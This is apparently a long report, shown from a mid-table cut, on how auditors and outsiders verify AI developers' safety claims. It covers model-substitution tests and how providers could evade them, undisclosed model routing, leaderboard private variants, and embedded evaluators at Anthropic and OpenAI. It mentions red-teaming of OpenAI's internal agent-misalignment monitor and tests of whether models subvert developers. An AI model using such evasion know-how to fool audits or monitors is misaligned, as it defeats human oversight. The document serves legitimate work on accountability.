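| Material due for deletion | A court can order the company to keep it | Can ask for a contract term, and report a breach |
| Internal messages | Can demand them, subject to objections | Sees what the company agrees to provide |
| Messages on a personal phone | Can demand relevant ones from the owner | Needs the owner's consent |
| A reluctant witness | Can require testimony under oath | Can only ask for an interview |
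| Former staff and customers | Can send them subpoenas | Can write to them |

A private auditor cannot protect a witness from being fired. The auditor's main leverage is the report, which, if the contract allows it, can list the requests the company refused.

### Weighing a statement that nobody can check

Sometimes one witness describes a spoken waiver, the other person denies it, and there is no relevant message or log. The auditor then needs to consider how likely the witness would be to say this if it were false.

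Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a manager waived an evaluation, which is odds of 1 to 4. An employee then reports the waiver. If such an employee would report it in 80% of cases where it happened and 10% where it didn't, the report is eight times as likely if the waiver happened as if it didn't. The odds rise to 8 to 4, a 67% chance. If the employee had a serious grievance, the 10% might instead be 40%, and the odds would rise only to 2 to 4, a 33% chance.

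A second witness, as reliable as the first, who independently heard the manager say it would raise the probability from 67% to 94%. Someone who only repeats the first witness's story adds almost nothing. An auditor will never know these percentages precisely, but the example shows why independence matters more than the number of witnesses.

A person's admission of their own mistake deserves more weight than an accusation against a rival, because the speaker usually has less reason to invent it. A specific account is better than a vague one, mainly because it gives the auditor more to check. An account is also more credible if the witness told someone else at the time, before any dispute began. A witness's seniority is a poor guide, since a senior manager may know less about a small experiment than the engineer who ran it.

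The standard of proof should depend on what the auditor intends to do. One credible account is enough to justify searching another set of logs or running an evaluation that someone may have skipped, because those steps do little harm if the witness is wrong. One account is not enough to report as fact that a named manager broke a rule. The auditor should instead report that one employee described a waiver, that the manager denied it, and that no record settles the question. Wijk and colleagues took much the same approach to an OpenAI researcher's remark about training agents to collaborate.

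## What can outsiders detect without the developer's records?

An outsider without interviews, subpoenas or logs can still prompt a developer's public models and study the answers. Customers, journalists and victims also hold records that the developer can't edit or withhold.

### Testing whether a model has changed

Companies sell access to models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The customer names a model and gets text back, but doesn't see which weights produced it. A provider could save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by substituting a cheaper model. The release record would then describe a model that customers no longer receive.

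Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The tester picks a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token.
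4. The program calculates a distance between the two sets of answers. If they come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set.
5. The tester compares the trusted copy with itself many times to learn how large a distance chance alone produces, and sets the alarm at a level that chance exceeds only 5% or 1% of the time.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at six of 50 positions on average, two answers from the API also match at six, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the API at only five. The distance between the trusted copy and the API is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If comparing the trusted copy with itself gives a distance of 2 or more in only four of 1,000 trials, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

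With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It detected the mildest quantisation much less often. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test caught every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

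The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they would have expected fewer than one false alarm. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Together AI had disclosed that it quantised models, so either the tested endpoints were not quantised or the test failed to detect the quantisation. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

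A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but not why. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own settings for randomness, hidden instructions and software, usually without documenting them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a different test flagged 78% of swaps to another model and only 8% of slight changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases where only the model's reasoning effort had changed. A safety auditor might want to know about such a change, but couldn't report it as a substitution.

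### How a provider could avoid detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat several methods of detection.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying writing style | Sample answers from each candidate model | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on quantised models |
| Asking the model what it is | Only a prompt | Answers give the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can change them |
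| Benchmark scores | Known scores for the original | Quantised models score almost the same |
| Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token | A copy of the weights, and a provider that reveals the numbers | Results vary with hardware and software; many providers reveal few or none |
| Trusted hardware that certifies which model ran | The provider's cooperation | Few ways to make a provider adopt it |

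They also tested Gao and colleagues' method and got worse results. For smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. For larger ones, its detection rate was little higher than its false-alarm rate when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of requests.

Occasional substitution is hard to detect because the test measures a squared distance. If a provider substitutes a share ρ of the answers, the distance shrinks to ρ² of what it would be if every answer were substituted. If a fifth of the answers are substituted, 4% of the signal remains, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, that would still cost less than $25. A more serious problem is that the provider may recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by changing their prompts and mixing them with ordinary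 traffic.

Most of these tests also assume that the tester has a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that ranks each API answer against about 100 answers from a local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. No outsider has the weights of a model like Claude or GPT-5, so the tester can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. This could reveal an unannounced change, but not whether the original was the model that the company had evaluated. An outside evaluator who saved answers from pre-release testing would have a better reference.

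### Unannounced models on a public leaderboard

Developers sometimes test models publicly before announcing them. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025. They recorded which models took part. Because an alias alone doesn't reveal who made a model, they also recorded how the models answered questions about their identity.

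"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of Chatbot Arena, attributed 27 private model variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for models that process images was included. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

A random sample of that size would have had about a 95% chance of including a variant that appeared in one of every 2,000 contests throughout the period. It could easily have missed a variant that was online for only a few days. Cai and colleagues showed that hidden instructions can make a model name the wrong developer, so some of the attributions could also be wrong.

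LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists what the operator considers factual errors, but does not include the count of 27. LMArena knows who submitted each model, so this omission makes the count more credible. It rejected the claim that the practice was an unstated policy favouring large companies, saying that it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. However, it also promised to state explicitly in a future version that developers may test several variants, so the existing rules could probably have been clearer.

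The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that this difference was within the margin of error. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption. The paper's figures for those gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that LMArena's early replies ignored the central issue, that companies could leave weaker results unpublished.

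An auditor can use the aliases and dates as a list of models from outside the company's records, and ask the developer for the matching register entries, without settling the argument about scores. The auditor could also ask whether customers received the variant that earned the published score, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that they did.

### When ChatGPT switched models

In September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers noticed that they were getting replies from a model they hadn't chosen. One complained in a forum post, *There’s been no official announcement, no consent*, that "GPT-5" appeared under replies even with GPT-4o selected. The Decoder reported that users also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user's self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates that discovery to 27 September and attributes it to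 telemetry (technical data about how the service handled each message).

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system chose a model separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had switched.

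OpenAI had partly disclosed the routing earlier that month, when it announced a similar safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's description covered many more conversations, so users mainly discovered that the system applied more widely than the announcement suggested. Their complaints don't show how often the routing occurred, because people who didn't notice it had no reason to post.

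These users relied on labels and technical data from OpenAI's own service. If OpenAI had removed both, they would have had to judge by the style of the replies. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes style as weak evidence when a provider substitutes models in realistic ways.

A statistical test might also have missed the routing, since a prompt from an encyclopaedia is unlikely to count as emotional. The tester would have needed prompts about distress, and answers to the same prompts from before the change. Comparing emotional prompts with neutral ones would not have been enough, because even a single model should answer them differently.

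### What journalists found out about a Microsoft customer

Outside evidence can also show how a customer uses a company's services, as it did with Israel's Ministry of Defense, which buys AI services and storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. After press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service.

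On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the services it provided to Israel's Ministry of Defense.

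| | Review published in May | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Had the technology harmed people, or had the ministry broken the terms? | Had a military unit stored surveillance recordings on Azure? |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Result | No evidence found | Evidence for parts of the report, including storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services |
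| Not examined | Use on the ministry's own servers and other companies' clouds | The contents of the ministry's files |

The Covington review used Microsoft's own records, so the company probably held much of the relevant evidence in May. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek described internal Microsoft data that linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the intelligence unit in question. The journalists mainly contributed a precise allegation. Investigators who know the unit, the type of data and the service can search for particular invoices and messages. If they ask only whether anyone has misused a product, they must rely much more on what employees choose to mention.

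Some evidence suggests that employees did not mention everything. Arab News, citing The Guardian, reported that the May finding relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Executives later worried that some of those staff had concealed information during the review, according to a Guardian article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. These accounts come from unnamed sources and don't establish that anyone lied.

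The press also uncovered what may have been an informal commitment, one that an auditor with only the standard contract would not have known to ask about. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, a senior Microsoft source told The Guardian that the company had insisted in conversations with Israeli defence officials that they not use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. The source's account doesn't make clear whether anyone wrote this condition down or whether the officials accepted it.

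Microsoft was limited in what it could confirm because it promises customers that it won't look at their content in this kind of investigation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that neither the company nor its outside investigators looked at customer content. Business records can show how much storage a customer bought, where the data sat and which AI services processed it, but not whether a file contains a phone call. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access.

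The final summary left the factual findings unchanged and announced an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns about how customers use the technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) noted that the summary did not establish what the ministry had stored or how it had used the data. Microsoft could not easily find out later, because the data had reportedly left its servers soon after The Guardian's story appeared. An investigator who expects publicity should therefore try to secure the relevant records before publication.

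### Models that stay inside the company

A model that only employees use has no public endpoint to test and no outside customers to complain. A developer might put the model on a leaderboard if it plans a release, but otherwise has little reason to. Outsiders may still learn of the model from a whistleblower, or because something goes wrong, as when Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack on its servers. If a model causes no trouble outside the company, outsiders may never notice it.

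Finding nothing is therefore much weaker evidence of absence for internal models than for public ones. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider has quantised a public model. If a test with a 77% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 19%. Now suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is using an unlisted internal model, and outsiders would notice such a model one time in 20. If no outsider has noticed one, the chance falls only to about 49%.

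## Do employee-level access and legal audit duties close the gaps?

An evaluator who works in a company's offices is much more likely to learn about an unlisted internal model than an outsider, who would find out only if it caused problems. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit small teams of evaluators, and Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor every year. How much these evaluators and auditors can find depends largely on what they still have to accept without checking.

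### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit by how much the auditor trusts the company. An auditor at the first level accepts most of what the company says, and one at the fourth assumes that the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks of testing one system, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
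| 2, moderate | Months with log samples, computing records, decision records and staff from several departments | That unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years with all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
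| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. Some contributors to their paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which conduct such reviews and would benefit from more demand for them.

A first-level audit is a poor way to look for undocumented deployments. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers judge the whole company by the result. A developer may have dozens of other checkpoints, customer versions and internal tools, some with broader permissions than the public product.

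At the second level, auditors read release checklists and ask staff how decisions are really made, so they could find an informal waiver if it concerned a system in their sample. At the third level, they would review training runs, deployments and safety exceptions as they happened. An auditor who hears of a spoken waiver the same week can question everyone involved while they still remember it.

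The third level isn't feasible yet, partly because compute accounting is difficult. Auditors also need ways to test confidential models without exposing them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system for this, but only with small models that were not in production.

Some obstacles are organisational. The third level calls for several accredited auditors who stay for years, take no money from the company and answer to a body that can inspect their work. The fourth adds chips that can certify what they ran, destructive tests on samples of those chips, and probably government involvement. In January 2026 the researchers thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

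METR's early reviews of Anthropic were close to the first level. METR (2025) assessed a pilot report on sabotage risk, for which Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including test results and information about safeguards. METR's exercise at four companies in early 2026 falls between the first and second levels, because METR tested internal models but accepted most facts about their use without verifying them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is hard to place because its unusually detailed evidence was about one group of agents, while the scale measures confidence about a whole company.

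### The argument for working inside the company

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues argued for embedded assessments, in which evaluators have access like an employee's. They reasoned that many risks depend on a developer's live systems and working habits, which the company cannot easily package and send out. Evaluators on site can ask nearby staff about an unexpected finding and handle sensitive material under the company's own security controls. They may also find a weakness before it causes an incident.

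If an incident happens, a standing team already has its access terms and knows the systems. The investigators at OpenAI had neither advantage and needed three visits to obtain a fairly complete set of transcripts.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing tends to come too late. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper. The argument is still sound, since testing a finished model cannot show what staff did with earlier, unreleased versions.

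Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of agents, agents' permissions and security controls, and alignment |
| How do they get information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
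| How long do they stay? | A fixed, flexible or unlimited time | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
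| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time a government |

Access to staff is the most valuable of these for finding informal commitments. The paper's options include interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. An evaluator who sits in a launch meeting can hear a manager promise to delay a feature, even if the minutes leave it out. Staff who know an evaluator is present may save such remarks for afterwards, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the evaluators stayed.

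The paper also proposes that the developer grant any further request unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. A refusal would then at least leave a record.

Unannounced visits are well established in the nuclear industry, one of Charnock and colleagues' comparisons. US rules give the government's resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and forbid the operator to tell staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. At an AI developer, an unannounced query might be more useful than a visit. An evaluator with direct access to the compute scheduler could list every running model at a random hour, before anyone had time to shut one down.

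Escalation matters when a developer doesn't act on an evaluator's findings. The paper suggests that one senior employee be formally accountable for the response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. But if the senior employee granted the exemption in question, the evaluator would need to be able to go directly to the oversight body.

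### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the company understands about its own systems and what evaluators understand. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

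The team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has separated the team from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

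Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed, as Infobae reports.

These terms belong to the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

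METR's access to staff and documents looks like the second level on Brundage and colleagues' scale, and a stay of several years would bring it closer to the third. But the third level requires full access to all models, which METR can't have while architecture is excluded. Customer data is excluded too, which limits what METR can learn about promises to customers. If an account manager has agreed by email to switch off a customer's monitoring, the team may see the changed setting but not the email explaining it.

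As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report from the embedded team. It included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but the second took 11 weeks, so METR must have started it well before the team moved in. It is therefore too early to say whether employee-like access has revealed an exemption or a model that an ordinary review would have missed.

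### Exemptions that rest on a lawyer's advice

Excluding privileged information could hide the reasons for some exemptions. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications, written or spoken, between a lawyer and a client seeking legal advice. A company that shares the advice with an outsider may lose the privilege, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand to see the advice. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason for the exclusion.

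Suppose a company's safety framework requires a new evaluation after any "significant" change to a model. A team retrains a model, and a company lawyer tells the team's leader by phone that the change doesn't count as significant, so the team skips the evaluation. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the exemption depends on how the company interprets its rules, but here the interpretation was explained only in a privileged conversation.

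In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so an evaluator could still ask whether anyone tested the retrained model, what the retraining changed, and who decided to go ahead and when. But the team's leader could decline to repeat what the lawyer said, including any doubts the lawyer expressed. The evaluator would know that an evaluation was missing, but might be unable to tell whether the company had a reasonable argument for skipping it or had looked for an excuse.

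Staff may apply the exclusion too broadly. Advice is not privileged just because a lawyer gave it, and US courts often refuse to protect business advice from lawyers. But an engineer who doesn't know this may treat any meeting that a lawyer attended as off limits, and an evaluator has no judge to decide whether it is.

A company could reduce the problem by requiring the manager who skips a check to record the decision as their own, with a technical reason that doesn't quote the lawyer. It could also log each question that staff decline to answer because of privilege, with the date, the people involved and the general subject. Parties to US lawsuits usually have to provide a similar list of the documents they withhold, but the company's log would also have to cover conversations, because a phone call produces no document. Evaluators could then publish the number of safety exemptions that were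 based on legal advice they were not allowed to hear.

### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, on 16 November. Each has a different focus. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes from its announcement:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
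2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends on a complete list of internal uses, so Apollo would need to test whether the list is complete before endorsing the claim for the whole company.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will identify any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms resemble METR's at Anthropic. The larger difference between the two arrangements is OpenAI's control over interviews with staff.

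In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access for evaluators. Zvi argues that the new agreements fall short of this, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge because it presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord instead. OpenAI describes the access as covering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Zvi is right that this is less than an employee has, particularly with a list of approved interviewees. But OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still keep Altman's promise. Altman made the promise in public but set no deadline, so a breach would be hard to prove, as with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power.

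In an earlier exercise at OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment. METR reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that insider access helps to find technical weaknesses, but the exercise did not look for spoken waivers, so it provides no evidence about them.

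### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

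Even with employee-level access, evaluators may not have time to check every decision. Suppose six evaluators each work 40 hours a week for a 13-week quarter and spend half of those 3,120 hours on their own tests. They have 1,560 hours left to review decisions. If the company changes a safeguard or grants an exception 500 times a week, and each case takes half an hour to check, they would need 3,250 hours to check all of that quarter's cases, so they could check fewer than half.

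Reviewing a random sample of 300 cases would take only 150 hours. If all 300 were in order, the team could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the quarter's 6,500 cases were faulty. Six people can therefore learn whether careless exemptions are common. But if just one of the 6,500 cases were a dangerous exemption, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including it.

More evaluators and better use of the access would both help with this. A program that matches every running model to the release register takes the same time whether the team has six evaluators or 60. The team could then reserve interviews for unmatched models and the riskiest exemptions, where a person's judgement is hard to replace.

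### Money and personal ties

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They ask for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access.

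METR meets the plainest of these conditions because it takes no payment for the work. It acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

The harshest criticism comes from *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* by the newsletter author SE Gyges (2026). Gyges points out that free tokens are worth a lot of money and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes an accounting firm with similar ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

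He also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. By his account, METR's latest funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits he can't prove it. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the grant is part of that total, it accounts for about 14%, so METR could probably survive without it.

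The social ties are a stronger objection than the grant. An evaluator may find it hard to write that a friend broke a rule, and this would matter most for an undocumented waiver, where the finding depends on which of two people the evaluator believes. METR could assign such cases to staff with no connection to either person, and publish how it handles conflicts. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review them.

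Anthropic's other large arrangement, announced in September, involves more money. Accenture, the consulting company, will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. That is far more than Brundage and colleagues estimate even the highest levels of assurance would cost, so a lack of money is unlikely to be what prevents better audits of Anthropic.

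The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although Anthropic thinks the funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. Clubic notes that paying Accenture conflicts with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, which include financial independence. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. If much of that work involves Claude, the partnership probably also fails the open letter's condition on other business.

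Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture's evaluators could have excellent access and still publish little about an undocumented exemption, because Anthropic's newer partnerships start with narrower publication rights than METR has.

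### Who controls what the public reads

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the main difficulty was information that a company considers valuable intellectual property but an evaluator needs in order to judge a risk.

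Suppose an evaluator concludes that an unlisted internal model is dangerous because of a new training method. The company could reasonably redact the method. Readers would then learn that the model exists and that the evaluator is worried about it, but they could not check the argument. If the company also redacted the model's existence because competitors might infer a future product from it, readers would no longer learn about the undocumented deployment from the report.

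METR's right to comment on redactions offers some protection in the second case, since METR could state that Anthropic had removed something material. It has already shown some willingness to criticise the company, in its review of the February risk report. Anthropic gave it employee-like access five months after that review.

That is reasonable evidence against the claim that evaluators must always please the company, but it is only one case. METR has also left unflattering claims out of a report, partly to preserve its working relationships. The pressure to please the company is probably greatest over small matters, such as whether to mention a waiver that one employee described and another denied, because leaving it out seems to do little harm.

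Gyges objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. The arrangement is voluntary, so an evaluator who fears removal may soften a finding. But removing the team would be embarrassing because Anthropic has announced its presence, whereas a company could leave METR's earlier four-company exercise without public notice. METR has also promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report. The greater danger may be that a company keeps the evaluators but gradually stops inviting them to important meetings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence decisions.

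### What the law requires

A legal duty can keep an auditor in place after the company has lost interest. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). But because the developer hires the auditor, it can choose one that is easy to work with.

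The wording makes compliance the subject of the audit but does not specify how far the auditor must look. A cautious auditor could argue that compliance requires a completeness test, because a developer cannot have assessed a model it forgot to list. A less demanding auditor could check only that each model on the developer's list went through the stated procedure. Neither audit would probably cover a promise that never entered the framework. The auditor does have some leverage, because a developer that refuses interviews may struggle to find a reputable firm to sign the report.

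California's SB 53 does not require an audit. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how involved outside evaluators were with a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state can investigate only after the Attorney General suspects a violation.

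The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator instead of a hired auditor. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model's API or source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access or supply incomplete information up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

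The penalty for incomplete information can help the AI Office find undocumented deployments. The office could ask for a list of every model in internal use, and a company that deliberately omitted one would risk a large fine. But the company might reply that the Act does not cover a model it has never placed on the market. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models also give the office no express power to make employees attend interviews, so it can obtain documents more easily than it can learn about conversations.

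Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator could not use it to compel an interview or obtain a log, although a company that ignored its pledge might face public criticism.

| Arrangement | Can the auditor interview staff? | Can the auditor look for unlisted systems? |
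|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, except on excluded subjects | Yes, as far as its system access allows |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can request others | Only within the systems and data that OpenAI provides |
| Illinois SB 315 | The basic duty does not settle this | Only if the auditor treats a complete list as part of compliance |
| California SB 53 | It requires no auditor | It requires no auditor |
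| EU AI Act, rules on models | The regulator can request information, but has no express power to compel interviews | The regulator can demand a list, if the Act covers the models |
| White House accord | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have much stronger powers. US law allows the examiner of a national bank to examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. With similar powers, an AI auditor could ask a manager whether they had waived an evaluation, and the manager could be prosecuted for knowingly giving a false answer.
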